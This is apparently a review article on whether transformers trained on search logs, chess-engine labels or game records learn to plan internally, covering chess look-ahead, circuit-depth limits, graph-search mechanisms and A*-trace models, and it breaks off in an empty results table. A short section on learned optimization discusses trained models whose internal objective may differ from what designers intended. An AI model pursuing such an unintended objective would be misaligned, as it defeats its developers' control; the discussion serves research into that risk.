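# Training transformers on search traces and expert game records: whether they learn to plan internally

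## Search, look-ahead and learned evaluation: the question and its terms

Researchers have trained transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, to find paths through mazes, solve number puzzles and play chess. People and conventional programs do these tasks at least partly by planning, which means working out what would follow from an action before taking it. The transformers learn from records of that planning, such as a search algorithm's log, a chess engine's evaluations or the moves of a finished game. They may learn to plan themselves, or they may learn something else that gives the same answers most of the time.

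For example, *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) uses a puzzle in which White has a single winning move, knight to g6. Black's only reply is to take the knight with a pawn. This opens the file in front of Black's king, and White's rook delivers checkmate on h4. A "move" here means one move by one player, so the rook's move is the third. This sequence of best play by both sides is called the principal variation.

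Suppose a transformer is given a chess position and answers "knight to g6". It may have written out a search before answering, in which it tried rook to h4, wrote that the pawn still shielded the king, went back, tried the knight move, and followed the capture to mate. It may instead have written no search but computed an internal representation of the rook on h4 while processing the board, and that representation raised the score of the knight move. Or it may have represented no later position and relied on an association learned from its training data, which held many boards with a cornered king, a knight near g6 and a rook free to move across, where the sacrifice was usually right.

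Search means generating several possible futures, comparing them and choosing by the comparison. Look-ahead is weaker. It means using a representation of a future state or move to decide the present move, whether or not the network considers alternatives. A network that represented only the line knight, pawn, rook would look ahead without searching, and Jenner and colleagues note that they tested one line of play, not the comparison of several. Internal look-ahead takes place in the network's activations, the intermediate numbers of a single run, whereas written search takes place in the text that a model generates before its answer. Amortized evaluation is a learned direct mapping from a position to a value or a move, which takes the place of a search run earlier to make the training labels. One network can use different methods in different positions. Jenner and colleagues claim look-ahead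 only for some positions and think that simpler ones may not need it.

### What one forward pass can and cannot do

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a vector. The vectors go through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, attention lets every position take in information from earlier positions, and a small feed-forward network then transforms each position's vector separately. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. One run through the stack is called a forward pass, and it uses the same number of layers however hard the question is.

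To write more than one token, the model appends its choice to the text and runs again. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, write f for the function from a text to its next token and define k steps of generation by

f⁰(x) = x,  fᵏ⁺¹(x) = fᵏ(x) · f(fᵏ(x)),

where the dot joins the new token to the end of the text. The repetition matters because information within a pass only travels upward through the layers. A result from the last layer can get back to the first only as a generated token, which Merrill and Sabharwal liken to a recurrent state. A sixteen-layer model that must answer at once performs sixteen layers of computation in sequence. If it writes a hundred tokens first, the longest chain of dependent steps grows to about sixteen hundred layers.

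Written search can therefore continue for as long as the text has room, but internal look-ahead must finish within the network's layers. Each layer processes all input positions in parallel, so this look-ahead can be wide, but it cannot be deep. Most chess networks in this literature have this limit because they take in a whole board and return a judgement in one pass, without writing any text.

### Tree search, policy and value

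A conventional chess program searches a tree. The root is the current position, or state, and each legal move leads to another state. *Stream of Search (SoS)* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2024), a study of a small language model trained on written-out searches, describes the process in plain terms. Expanding a state means generating its neighbours. The frontier is the set of states that have been generated but not yet explored, and algorithms differ largely in which frontier state they explore next. A heuristic estimates how far a state is from the goal. Pruning discards branches that look hopeless, and backtracking returns to an earlier state when a branch fails.

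The branching factor is the number of moves available at each state, roughly thirty in chess. This gives about 27,000 possible sequences three moves ahead and about 24 million five moves ahead. A program also has to assume that the opponent will choose the most damaging reply. Without good heuristics and aggressive pruning, it could not search far ahead.

In many modern engines, neural networks guide the search. A policy gives a probability for each available move, and a value estimates the outcome of a position. A program can also choose moves using either one alone. With a policy, it plays the most probable move. With a value network, it evaluates the position after each legal move and picks the move that leads to the best one. This second method is strictly a search one move deep, but ordinary program code compares the positions and the network only scores each one.

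Monte Carlo tree search uses the policy and value together to run hundreds or thousands of simulations before each move. Each simulation starts at the current position, follows a path through the tree built so far, adds a new position at the end, evaluates it with the value network and passes the result back to every position along the path. When choosing the path, the algorithm favours moves that the policy rates highly, moves with good results so far, and moves it has rarely tried. Promising moves are visited more often, and the engine plays the most visited one. Earlier versions evaluated positions by playing random games to the end, hence the name. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes the training loop that DeepMind's AlphaZero introduced and that Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, follows. The engine plays against itself using search,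 then trains the policy to match the share of visits each move received and the value network to predict how the game ended.

The network in such a system is an imperfect substitute for the search. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) reports a tournament between chess programs in which AlphaZero earned an Elo rating of 1777 using its policy alone and 2470 using 400 search simulations per move.

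### What the training data shows and hides

A search trace records the steps a search algorithm takes to reach a solution. In *Beyond A\**, Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) logged the steps of A\*, a standard shortest-path algorithm, and wrote each log as a sequence of tokens. In their three-by-three example maze, one type of entry records that a cell has joined the frontier, and another records that the algorithm has expanded it. Each entry gives the cell's coordinates, the cost of reaching it and the estimated cost from there to the goal. The cell at (1, 1) joins the frontier, but the algorithm never expands it. The final path doesn't include this cell, so a reader who saw only the path couldn't tell that it had been a candidate. Lehnert and colleagues call a model search-augmented if it trained on the problem, trace and solution, and solution-only if it trained without the trace.

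Even a search trace omits part of the search. The A* log contains the numbers that the algorithm compares but not the comparison itself, so a model has to infer the rule for picking the next cell. Gandhi and colleagues deliberately left heuristic values and the pruning strategy out of their traces, hoping the model would form its own versions and improve them.

Engine labels record only the result of a search. Ruoss and colleagues took ten million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, the strongest conventional engine at the time, spend 50 milliseconds on each position and another 50 on each legal move. The resulting label is a win percentage or the best move. The dataset contains none of the many lines Stockfish examined. It also omits the distance to a forced mate, because the team set every forced mate to 100 percent. For the puzzle above, the labels would give knight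 to g6 as the best move with a 100 percent chance of winning, but they would include nothing about the rook.

Leela's visit counts show how the search divided its effort among the possible first moves, but not what it found below them. They therefore hold less information than a full search trace and more than the search's final result. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) raise two further objections to training a network to imitate these counts. First, the counts are a noisy guide to which move wins most often when play continues without search. Second, the training positions come from games played with search, and a network playing without search will reach different ones.

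Game transcripts record the moves played, including blunders, but not the lines players rejected or any evaluation beyond the final result. Unlike labelled positions, they include the continuation, so a model that predicts transcripts trains on what followed each move. Such a model must also reconstruct the board from the moves, and interpretability researchers have found that some do. Jenner and colleagues rightly treat this as separate from look-ahead, since a representation of the present board does not include future ones.

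Gandhi and colleagues think ordinary training text has the same defect as a transcript, in that most of it gives the outcome of a decision but not the process. A search-augmented model is trained on written-out searches, so the question is whether it learned the procedure or only imitates how one looks. A model trained only on labels or transcripts would have to develop look-ahead without being shown it, because it helped to predict the next label or move.

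### Direct, amortized and learned optimization

The interest in all this goes beyond chess. Beren Millidge (2022), in *Deconfusing direct vs amortised optimization*, separates two ways of arriving at a good answer. Direct optimization computes the answer when the situation arises, as Monte Carlo tree search does. Amortized optimization learns a function from a dataset of situations and solutions, and afterwards just applies the function. Put in chess terms, with Q(s, a) for the value of move a in position s, a direct optimizer works out

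a*(s) = argmaxₐ Q(s, a)

afresh at every move. An amortized learner instead solves

φ* = argmin_φ E₍ₛ,ₐ*₎∼D [ L(a*, f_φ(s)) ]

once, where D is the dataset, f_φ the network with parameters φ, and L the penalty for a wrong prediction. From then on it plays whatever f_φ* returns.

With unlimited computation, a direct optimizer finds the best move using only the rules of the game. An amortized optimizer instead converges on the best model of its dataset, and its performance outside that dataset depends on how well the learned function generalizes. Millidge applies this to safety, arguing that an amortized system should mostly stay near its past behaviour, while a direct optimizer can depart arbitrarily far from its own.

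By this classification, a network trained on engine labels is amortized because of how it was trained. It might still search when it runs, since one way to predict the output of a search is to carry one out. Millidge allows for this but doubts that a powerful optimizer could easily form within a forward pass, which has a fixed length and no support for branching. A reader replied under the post that the space of feed-forward networks is large and that nobody knows what architecture direct optimization needs. The reply seems fair, but it only keeps the possibility open. Millidge also considers optimizers that form across several passes linked by generated tokens, and written search would be the obvious example.

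Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) had named and defined the worrying case in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. A system is an optimizer if it internally searches a space of outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Learned optimization, or mesa-optimization, occurs when training produces a model that is itself an optimizer. Because the definition concerns internal structure, behaviour cannot settle whether a system meets it. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer, because its designer did all the optimizing. Look-ahead along one line would not meet the definition either, since it need not involve a search or an objective.

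A model that searches has to rank its options by some criterion. Training shapes that criterion only indirectly, so the danger they describe is that it may differ from the one the designers intended.

Hubinger and colleagues identified chess as a likely place for learned optimization. They reasoned that a straightforward network that learned to play well would plausibly have to perform something like tree search internally. Such networks now exist. The largest model of Ruoss and colleagues plays without explicit tree search and reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 against people, though only 2299 in a tournament against other programs. Researchers can therefore check whether a network that plays well does search internally.

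### Telling the explanations apart

A correct move is consistent with all three explanations, so distinguishing them takes other evidence. Unusual problems can provide some, because a search that applies the rules works on any legal board, whereas pattern knowledge should be less reliable where the patterns are unfamiliar. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a network on engine labels after removing all positions of certain kinds, such as those with three white queens, and then tested it on such boards and on shuffled starting positions. Neither success nor failure on tests like these is easy to interpret, since some patterns are general enough to carry over and a failure may mean only that the network represented an unusual board incorrectly.

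Solution depth offers another test. Search takes more computation the further away the solution lies, so written search should run longer on harder problems. A single forward pass can't use more computation on them, so the accuracy of internal look-ahead should hold up to some depth and then fall. Miłosz and colleagues score their chess networks separately on forced mates of different lengths and find this kind of decline. But a network that relies on pattern knowledge should also do worse on long mates, because they are harder to recognise.

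Recurrent networks allow a cleaner version of the test because they can run for extra steps before acting. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets in which a wrong push can make the level unsolvable. Six extra steps at the start raised its success rate by 4.7 percent, and the improvement was larger on levels with longer solutions. The improvement did not track the number of states that the search algorithm A* would have expanded, which suggests that the network uses the extra steps for a procedure other than A*.

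A more telling test is whether representations of the future affect the network's choice. A probe, a small model trained to read a fact off a network's activations, can show that the activations encode a future move, but not that the network uses it. Taufeeque and colleagues had a probe that predicted the player's future directions reasonably well, with a score of 72 out of 100. When they edited the activations to change the probe's reading, the player's behaviour changed to match in only 7 percent of cases. The figure was 49 percent when they did the same for the directions in which boxes would move, and they took these box directions to be the network's plan.

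Activation patching, a related method, replaces part of a network's activations with those from another input and measures how far the output shifts. In the puzzle above, a researcher would disturb the network's representation of h4 and check whether its preference for g6 drops. A network can look ahead and still answer wrongly. Sandmann and colleagues found puzzles in which Leela's network represents the winning line in its middle layers and then overrides it with a safer move.

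It is hardest to establish that a network compares alternatives, and two teams studying the same Sokoban architecture reached different conclusions. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, require a planning agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act under their influence. They observed the network extending plans forward from the boxes and backward from the targets and dropping blocked routes, and they likened the process to a parallel bidirectional search. Taufeeque and colleagues use "search" only for a choice among competing plans according to their predicted value. They found neither simultaneous plans nor a value attached to each, and concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search. Much of this disagreement is about what "search" means. A network that revises one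 plan until it works is looking ahead, even if it never compares that plan with another.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes parallel internal pathways in Leela for different candidate moves. A network would need something like these pathways whether it compared the lines that could follow each move or scored thirty moves at once by pattern alone. To decide between the two explanations, an experimenter would have to find a representation of each line's outcome, alter one of them, and check whether the choice of move changes accordingly.

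## What one forward pass can search: theory and small graph tasks

Finding a path through a graph is one of the simplest problems that call for search. A graph consists of points, called vertices, joined by edges, and in a directed graph each edge runs one way. A solver given a start and a goal must choose a first edge, and a wrong choice may lead to a dead end that becomes apparent only several steps later. Chess positions and the legal moves between them also form a directed graph, but it is far too large to write down. With small graphs, researchers can prove what a transformer can compute, train one on as many examples as they like, and then examine how the trained network works internally.

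### The limit on serial computation

Theorists treat a forward pass as a circuit, a network of simple gates connecting input to output. The circuit's depth is the length of its longest chain of gates, and the number of layers fixes this depth. The problems such circuits can solve form a class called TC⁰. Its circuits have constant depth, and their number of gates grows polynomially with the input length. Each gate computes AND, OR, NOT or a majority vote over any number of inputs.

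Merrill and Sabharwal build on earlier proofs that transformers that answer immediately can solve only problems in the complexity class TC⁰. Deciding whether a directed graph has a path from one vertex to another is among the hardest problems in another class, NL. Complexity theorists generally assume, but have not proved, that NL contains problems outside TC⁰. If they are right, no fixed-depth transformer that answers immediately can solve the path problem for graphs of every size, however it is trained.

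How far written tokens raise the limit depends on how many the model may write. Merrill and Sabharwal show that if the number grows only with the logarithm of the input length, a transformer still cannot solve directed connectivity, again under standard assumptions. With a number proportional to the input length, it can simulate any finite automaton, a machine that reads its input once while keeping track of a fixed set of states. With a quadratic number, it can run a known algorithm for directed connectivity. With a polynomial number, it can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time. The proof constructs a transformer that simulates a Turing machine, writing one token per machine step. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) likewise reports that essentially all known results without a chain of thought fall inside TC⁰, and that a transformer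 with an unbounded chain can simulate any Turing machine.

Those results concern what some transformer could do with ideal weights, whereas *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) examines what a trained transformer can do without its written steps. The main test is to multiply a long sequence of rearrangements of five objects, each chosen from a set of sixty rearrangements, which seems to require keeping a running product. Small transformers that learned to write out the running product solved sequences of every length tested, from 8 to 128. When the experimenters erased the written products before the answer, accuracy fell to chance, one in sixty. Models that never wrote anything did well only on short sequences, though extra layers let them handle longer ones. The underlying theorem holds for any training method, so better training data can't give a single pass unlimited serial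 depth.

### Reaching further by working in parallel

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) prove in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that a transformer can solve graph connectivity if its number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input length. This growth rate alone doesn't determine how large a graph a real network can handle, but they calculate that 32 layers are enough for graphs of up to 128 vertices and 80 layers for graphs of up to 2.1 billion. These figures fit a rule of two layers for each doubling of the number of vertices, plus eighteen layers of overhead. Adding layers is also more efficient than widening the network, since the width would have to grow faster than any polynomial in the input length to get the same result.

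Searching from every vertex at once takes fewer layers than walking from the start one edge per layer, which needs six layers to cover six steps. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) extracted such a parallel procedure, which they call path-merging, from transformers they had trained to find paths. For each vertex, the model stores a set of the vertices reachable from it, and each layer adds the sets stored for the farthest vertices in that set.

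In a small example graph, one corridor from the start S runs S → A → B → C → G and another runs S → P → Q → R → T. The goal is G, so the network must output A rather than P.

| Vertex | Set after the first layer | After the second | After the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A, B | A, B, C | A, B, C, G |
| B | B, C | B, C, G | B, C, G |
| C | C, G | C, G | C, G |
| P | P, Q | P, Q, R | P, Q, R, T |
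| Q | Q, R | Q, R, T | Q, R, T |
| R | R, T | R, T | R, T |

In the first layer, each vertex adds its direct successor to its set. In the second, A adds the set of B, the vertex at the edge of its own set, which brings in C. In the third, A adds C's set, which by now includes the goal, G. The goal is now in A's set but not in P's, so the answer is A. On longer corridors, the reach would double with each layer, from 1 step to 2, 4 and 8, so six layers could cover at most 32 steps.

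This counts as search in a minimal sense, because the network computes where each branch leads and chooses between branches only by whether they contain the goal. The method depends on having the whole graph in the prompt, which gives every vertex a token whose activations can hold its set. A chess network receives only the current board and would have to construct later positions itself. It cannot store every line of play even a few moves ahead, so any look-ahead would have to be far more selective.

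### What training finds

Saparov and colleagues set the task of naming the next vertex on a path from start to goal in a directed graph without cycles. They measured difficulty by how far a solver must search to determine the first edge. That distance is the length of the correct path or of the longest competing branch, whichever is shorter, because a solver that has followed every wrong branch to its end can pick the right one by elimination.

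They trained six-layer transformers on 883 million examples from each of three sources, with graphs of at most 41 vertices. Most of the randomly generated graphs needed only one or two steps of search, and deeper problems were exponentially rarer. The model trained on them did badly even at depths included in its training, such as five. The model trained on star-shaped graphs, in which several paths run out from the start, did less well on random graphs. The third source was a "balanced" set in which every depth was equally common and extra vertices and edges made shortcuts useless. The model trained on it answered almost perfectly on all three kinds of graph. When the training set stopped at depth 12, however, the model could solve problems at depths 13 and 14 but no deeper.

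To learn how the successful models worked, the team perturbed individual attention weights to find those that affected the answer, then used activation patching to identify what information each of these depended on. Next, they checked whether an unbroken series of merges linked the vertices of the correct path to the output. Path merging explained almost all of the examples from the trained models and, as expected, failed on an untrained network. The models did not always merge the largest sets they could, since they had more layers than their problems required, and this may be why the one trained up to depth 12 went no further than depth 14. Saparov and colleagues allow that the models may also use other methods or heuristics on some inputs.

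With eight layers and 236 million examples, the share of training runs that reached 99.5 percent accuracy shrank towards zero as the graphs grew. Lack of depth was not the obstacle, because eight layers of merging could cover 128 steps, far more than these graphs required. Adding parameters did not help either. On graphs of 31 vertices, larger models reached a first plateau sooner, but the team saw no relation between a model's size and the amount of training it needed to get past that plateau.

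They also let the model work in steps. In one version, it received a partial record of a depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end before backing up, and had to predict the next vertex visited. Three layers were enough to learn this at every graph size they tried, but learning still became harder as graphs grew. Larger models needed fewer examples but more computation overall. These results weaken the claim that chain of thought does not help, because working in steps removed the need for more layers, even though learning remained difficult.

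Saparov and colleagues conclude that future transformers will not solve the search task with standard training, but their evidence supports a narrower claim, since it comes from small networks trained from scratch on graphs of a few dozen vertices. They concede that much larger models might acquire the ability, and that a curriculum of gradually harder problems or an architecture that repeats its layers could make it easier to learn. The task may also be part of the difficulty. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) describes the balanced graphs as closely related to a task on star-shaped graphs that transformers are known to struggle with, and attributes part of that struggle to peculiarities of the star task itself. In *The Depth Ceiling* (2026), small transformers discovered a way to plan three steps ahead within a pass, where earlier work had reported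 complete failure, but their performance fell quickly when the graphs became deeper or branched more.

### When the problems are too deep for the network

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, explain one way training goes wrong. Their network receives an undirected graph and must state for every pair of vertices whether a path connects them. They prove that a simplified transformer with L layers, which append their results to the input instead of adding them in, can handle every graph of diameter up to 3ᴸ. The diameter is the longest of the shortest paths between connected vertices, so two layers can handle graphs with a diameter of up to 9 steps, and three layers up to 27.

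The factor of three follows from the form of attention. Let A be the adjacency matrix, with a 1 wherever an edge joins two vertices and 1s along the diagonal. The entry of Aᵏ for two vertices is then positive exactly when they lie at most k steps apart. The network starts from H = [I, A], where I is the identity matrix. With the simplest choice of weights, and leaving out a constant factor, an attention layer computes

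(H Hᵀ) H = (I + A²) [I, A] = [I + A², A + A³].

The highest power has gone from 1 to 3, and the next layer takes it to 9. In the graph, a vertex attends to any vertex whose neighbourhood overlaps its own, which may be two steps away. It then copies that vertex's neighbourhood, which extends one step further.

A matching proof shows that, for any choice of nonnegative weights, an L-layer network fails on some graph of diameter 3ᴸ + 1. Trained networks behaved as the theory predicts even when their weights could be negative. Two-layer models were at least 99 percent accurate on pairs of nodes up to 9 steps apart, and three-layer models on pairs up to 27 steps apart. Both were unreliable at longer distances.

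Yet a standard two-layer transformer failed on nearly every graph made of two separate chains of ten vertices, even though it had been trained on random 20-vertex graphs until it was almost perfect on new ones. No path in a two-chain graph is longer than 9 steps, so the problem was within the model's capacity. Ye and colleagues show that the weights of their simplified model split into two parts. One part multiplies adjacency matrices, as above. The other uses only edge counts, predicting a connection whenever both vertices have many edges, which is usually right on random graphs.

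The training data determines whether the model relies more on matrix multiplication or on the edge-counting shortcut. When two connected vertices are more than 3ᴸ steps apart, matrix multiplication can't find the connection, so training on that pair strengthens only the shortcut. Disconnected graphs weaken the shortcut because it predicts connections that don't exist. If the training set contains enough graphs beyond the network's capacity, the shortcut grows. When Ye and colleagues removed those graphs, the standard transformer learned a method that also worked on the two chains. A few graphs beyond capacity did no harm, but a model trained only on shorter paths failed on the longest ones it could have handled.

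A chess engine's labels often depend on lines of play far longer than a network could follow in its layers. If the same pressure applies in chess, training on many of those labels would favor pattern knowledge, even in a network able to look a few moves ahead. The proof covers a simplified model on random graphs, so it gives only a reason to expect that chess networks mix lookahead with pattern knowledge.

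### Coordinates in place of paths

A network can sometimes answer questions about paths without following any. In *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, Roy and Saparov (2025) trained each four-layer transformer on a single fixed graph. The prompt gave only two vertices, and the network answered yes or no to whether a path connected them. It therefore had to store the graph in its weights and infer the connections missing from its training data.

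On a grid whose edges all point right or up, it is easy to tell whether one vertex can reach another. If Ψ(v) is the list of coordinates of vertex v, a path from u to v exists exactly when every entry of Ψ(v) − Ψ(u) is zero or more. A network that learns the coordinates needs one subtraction, however long the path. The transformers came close to perfect accuracy on two-dimensional grids of 100 vertices, and larger models did better. This is a very pure form of amortized evaluation, because the learned coordinates replace the whole search.

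Disconnected chains were harder. With 100 vertices in ten chains, test accuracy stayed near 80 percent, even for larger models. Two coordinates are enough to represent such graphs, although Roy and Saparov suggest that they have no simple low-dimensional coordinates. The vertex at position p in chain c can have the coordinates (p + Mc, p − Mc), with M larger than any chain is long. Both coordinates then rise along a chain, while between chains one rises and the other falls, so the test correctly reports no path. So a simple solution exists, but the models did not find it from the data they had. When the ten chains grew to 20 or more vertices each, which supplied more training pairs per chain, accuracy approached 100 percent.

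### Climbing a tree one level per layer

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, give the most complete account of internal look-ahead in a small model. They trained a six-layer transformer with 1.2 million parameters to write the path from the root of a 16-vertex tree to a given leaf. After training on 150,000 trees, it produced the exact path for 99.7 percent of 15,000 new ones. Because it writes only the path, it has to work out the route in one forward pass to choose the first vertex.

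The model works backwards from the goal. Every vertex in a tree has only one parent, so the path up from the goal never branches. For each edge, the first layer attaches the parent vertex's name to the child vertex. The model also copies the goal to the last position in the prompt. In each later layer, an attention head finds the edge that ends at the current vertex and copies that vertex's parent, which moves one level up the tree. Six layers allow five such steps.

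For goals further away, the model runs the same climb in parallel from other vertices and stores the partial paths at positions no longer used for anything else, such as those of commas. It then joins a stored path to the one climbing from the goal. If neither method reaches far enough, it guesses, favouring children that are not dead ends.

The causal evidence is strong. Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the output of each attention head with its output on a different tree that had the same vertex at the relevant height above the goal. If the head only records that vertex, the swap should make no difference. The model performed nearly as well after the swap for paths of up to five steps. Disturbing the stored partial paths had no effect on paths of up to four steps, very little at five, and a significant effect on longer ones.

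By the definitions used here, this mechanism is mostly look-ahead without search, because the climb from the goal considers no alternatives. Until it uses the stored paths, it is also less efficient than path-merging, because it advances one step per layer while path-merging doubles the distance covered. The team analysed only prompts that list the edges from the leaves upwards, and they do not claim that large language models use the same mechanism.

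### Searching over many passes

A transformer can solve the tree task with fewer layers by writing out its intermediate steps. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) studies single-layer transformers that write the path from goal to root and then reverse it. A model can also combine written steps with more layers. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) describes a depth-first search in which a k-layer network looks 1 + 2ᵏ⁻³ steps ahead at each point, or nine steps for six layers, and shows that gradient-based training can reach this solution from suitably chosen written examples.

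*Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies a transformer that learns to explore a hidden tree without any examples. At each step the model is told which vertex it has reached and whether this is a branching point, a dead end or the goal. It then moves down to a chosen child or back up, and it is rewarded only for reaching the goal. The proof shows that two attention heads learn different roles. One finds the children the model has already tried at the current vertex and lowers their scores. The other raises the score of going up at a dead end and lowers it at a branching point. Once the model has tried every child of a branching point, all the downward moves have low scores, so going up has the highest score.

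The model learns the skill in two stages. Training on trees one level deep teaches it to leave dead ends, but its success on deeper trees still falls exponentially with depth because it does not reliably back out of a branch after trying all of that branch's children. Further training on trees two levels deep teaches it to do this, and the policy then works on deeper trees up to any depth fixed in advance. If some branches are more likely to contain the goal and later rewards count for less, the best policy tries the likelier branches first, and in simulations, training produced this policy.

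Yang and colleagues make the proof tractable by fixing much of the attention pattern beforehand and freezing some of the weights between the stages. The task's rules also help. An episode ends in failure if the model repeats a move at the same vertex, so a model that leaves a branch early can never return to it. Depth-first search is therefore the only kind of policy that always finds the goal. The environment also supplies the state that each move leads to. A model that writes out a search before answering has to produce those states itself, and an error in one of them can make everything after it wrong.

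## Models trained to write out A* search

A search algorithm can generate as many correct search logs as an experiment needs, and a program can check a model's imitations of them step by step. Several teams have trained models on logs from A*, mostly for solving mazes. These models write long and often accurate logs, and they find more solutions than models trained on solutions alone. The search recorded in the logs may not be what causes the improvement, because a later team got similar results by training on mazes paired with logs from other mazes.

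### A* on a small maze

A* keeps a frontier of cells it has yet to expand and a closed set of those it has expanded. Each cell n has a score,

f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

where g(n) is the cost of the best route found so far from the start to n, and h(n) is an estimate of the cost from n to the goal. The algorithm repeatedly moves the frontier cell with the lowest score to the closed set and adds that cell's neighbours to the frontier, noting which cell it reached them from. When it closes the goal, it follows these notes back to the start to recover the path.

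In a maze, the usual estimate is the Manhattan distance, the number of horizontal and vertical steps to the goal if there were no walls. Each step has length one and reduces this distance by at most one, which guarantees that A* returns a shortest path. If the estimate is zero everywhere, A* becomes Dijkstra's algorithm, which spreads out from the start in all directions.

Lehnert and colleagues use a three-by-three maze as their example, with the start at (0, 2) and the goal at (1, 0). The search log has a "create" entry for each cell added to the frontier and a "close" entry for each cell moved to the closed set.

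| Entry | Cell | Cost so far, g | Estimate, h | Score, f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| create | (0, 2) | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| close | (0, 2) | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| create | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| close | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| create | (0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| create | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| close | (0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| create | (1, 0) | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| close | (1, 0) | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The model receives the third row as the tokens "create 0 1 c1 c2", without the score in the last column. The path follows the last row: (0, 2), (0, 1), (0, 0), (1, 0). After the algorithm created (0, 0) and (1, 1), the two cells tied, and this run expanded (0, 0) first. Expanding (1, 1) first would have led to a different path of the same length, so one maze can have several correct logs.

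To continue a log, a model must pick the right cell to close from those created but not yet closed, within a single forward pass. Writing the log breaks a long search into many small computations, each of which may be short enough for the network's layers to carry out.

### Procedure cloning

*Chain of Thought Imitation with Procedure Cloning* (Yang, Abbeel and colleagues, 2022) came two years before Lehnert and colleagues' work. It trained networks to imitate the steps of a search before choosing an action. Imitation learning usually trains a network on pairs of a situation and an expert's action. If the expert is a search algorithm, these pairs leave out everything it computed to reach the action. Procedure cloning keeps those intermediate results and trains the network to predict them before the action.

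In the maze experiments, the expert was breadth-first search, which visits all cells one step from the start, then all cells two steps away, and so on. Yang and colleagues took a snapshot each time the search expanded, recording which cells it had visited and by which move. Once the search had found the goal, the snapshots also recorded the route back. A convolutional network learned to turn each snapshot into the next. On a new maze, they applied the network repeatedly until the route back reached the agent's cell, then read off the move. The network navigated unseen mazes with 100 percent accuracy. A network trained only on the expert's moves solved nearly all of its training mazes but scored zero on large unseen ones.

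Another network learned to predict the search record as a side task but computed its move separately. Predicting the record helped in small mazes but not in large ones, so learning about the search was not enough unless the move also depended on it. Procedure cloning enforced that dependence in the mazes by making the network take its move from the last snapshot. A transformer that writes a trace and then a path can still attend to the original maze when it writes the path, so it may ignore the trace.

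For a set of miniature Atari games, the expert was Monte Carlo tree search, and Yang and colleagues kept only the best sequence of moves it found. Their transformer predicted where that sequence ended, then predicted its moves from last to first, finishing with the move to play now. This is look-ahead without search, because no alternatives appear. Lehnert and colleagues say that their work, unlike procedure cloning, includes failed attempts. That difference holds for the Atari games but not for the mazes, where the snapshots in procedure cloning covered every cell the search had visited.

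### Searchformer

Lehnert and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on an artificial vocabulary. An encoder reads the task and a decoder writes the plan. In search-augmented models, the decoder writes a search trace before the plan. The mazes measured up to 30 by 30 cells, of which 30 to 50 percent were walls.

The first dataset came from a version of A* that always broke ties the same way, so each maze had one correct log. A response counted as correct only if it matched the output of A* token for token. Search-augmented models did so on more than 90 percent of test mazes, with responses thousands of tokens long. Solution-only models wrote about a tenth as much and usually did worse. They caught up with the weakest search-augmented models only when the training set was large, and with 100,000 examples or fewer they did far worse. Making them larger did not help much when data was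 scarce.

The exact matches are good evidence that the models learned to carry out the search in text, at least on mazes like those in training. A model has to choose the same cell as A* hundreds of times in a row to reproduce such a log for an unseen maze. The matches do not show whether the model uses the log to find the path.

Accuracy declined as mazes grew, quickly for solution-only models and slowly for search-augmented ones. *Planning with Transformers* (Futuhi and Sturtevant, 2026) attributes the slower decline to the growing log, where the model must find the few entries relevant to each step. In the paper's alternative, an ordinary program stores the intermediate results and gives a small transformer only the ones it needs next. These transformers solved more than 99 percent of problems in two classic planning puzzles, but the training examples for those puzzles followed fixed recipes,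 such as taking every stack of blocks apart before building the required ones, so the models did not need to search. A more relevant result comes from mazes without loops, where the transformer carried out depth-first search while the program kept a stack of unfinished steps. This suggests that transformers can learn the individual steps of a search and that keeping track of a long search is a separate difficulty.

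For the second dataset, A* broke ties at random and varied the order in which it considered neighbouring cells. A model trained on these logs writes different traces for the same task. Lehnert and colleagues sampled 64 responses per task and counted the task as optimally solved if any response contained a shortest plan. The Sokoban results below depend on this generous standard.

The Sokoban puzzles had two boxes on a seven-by-seven grid. A state consists of the positions of the worker and both boxes, so there are many more states than in a maze. Some traces ran to almost 100,000 tokens, but the team kept only sequences of up to 10,000.

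They then trained the smallest search-augmented model on its own shorter traces. For each training puzzle, the model generated 32 responses. If the shortest response that ended in an optimal plan was shorter than the original trace, it replaced that trace in the training set. They fine-tuned the model on the new set, repeated the process twice, and called the resulting models Searchformers. They tested all the models on the same 200 puzzles.

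| Parameters | Model | Solved (%) | Solved optimally (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
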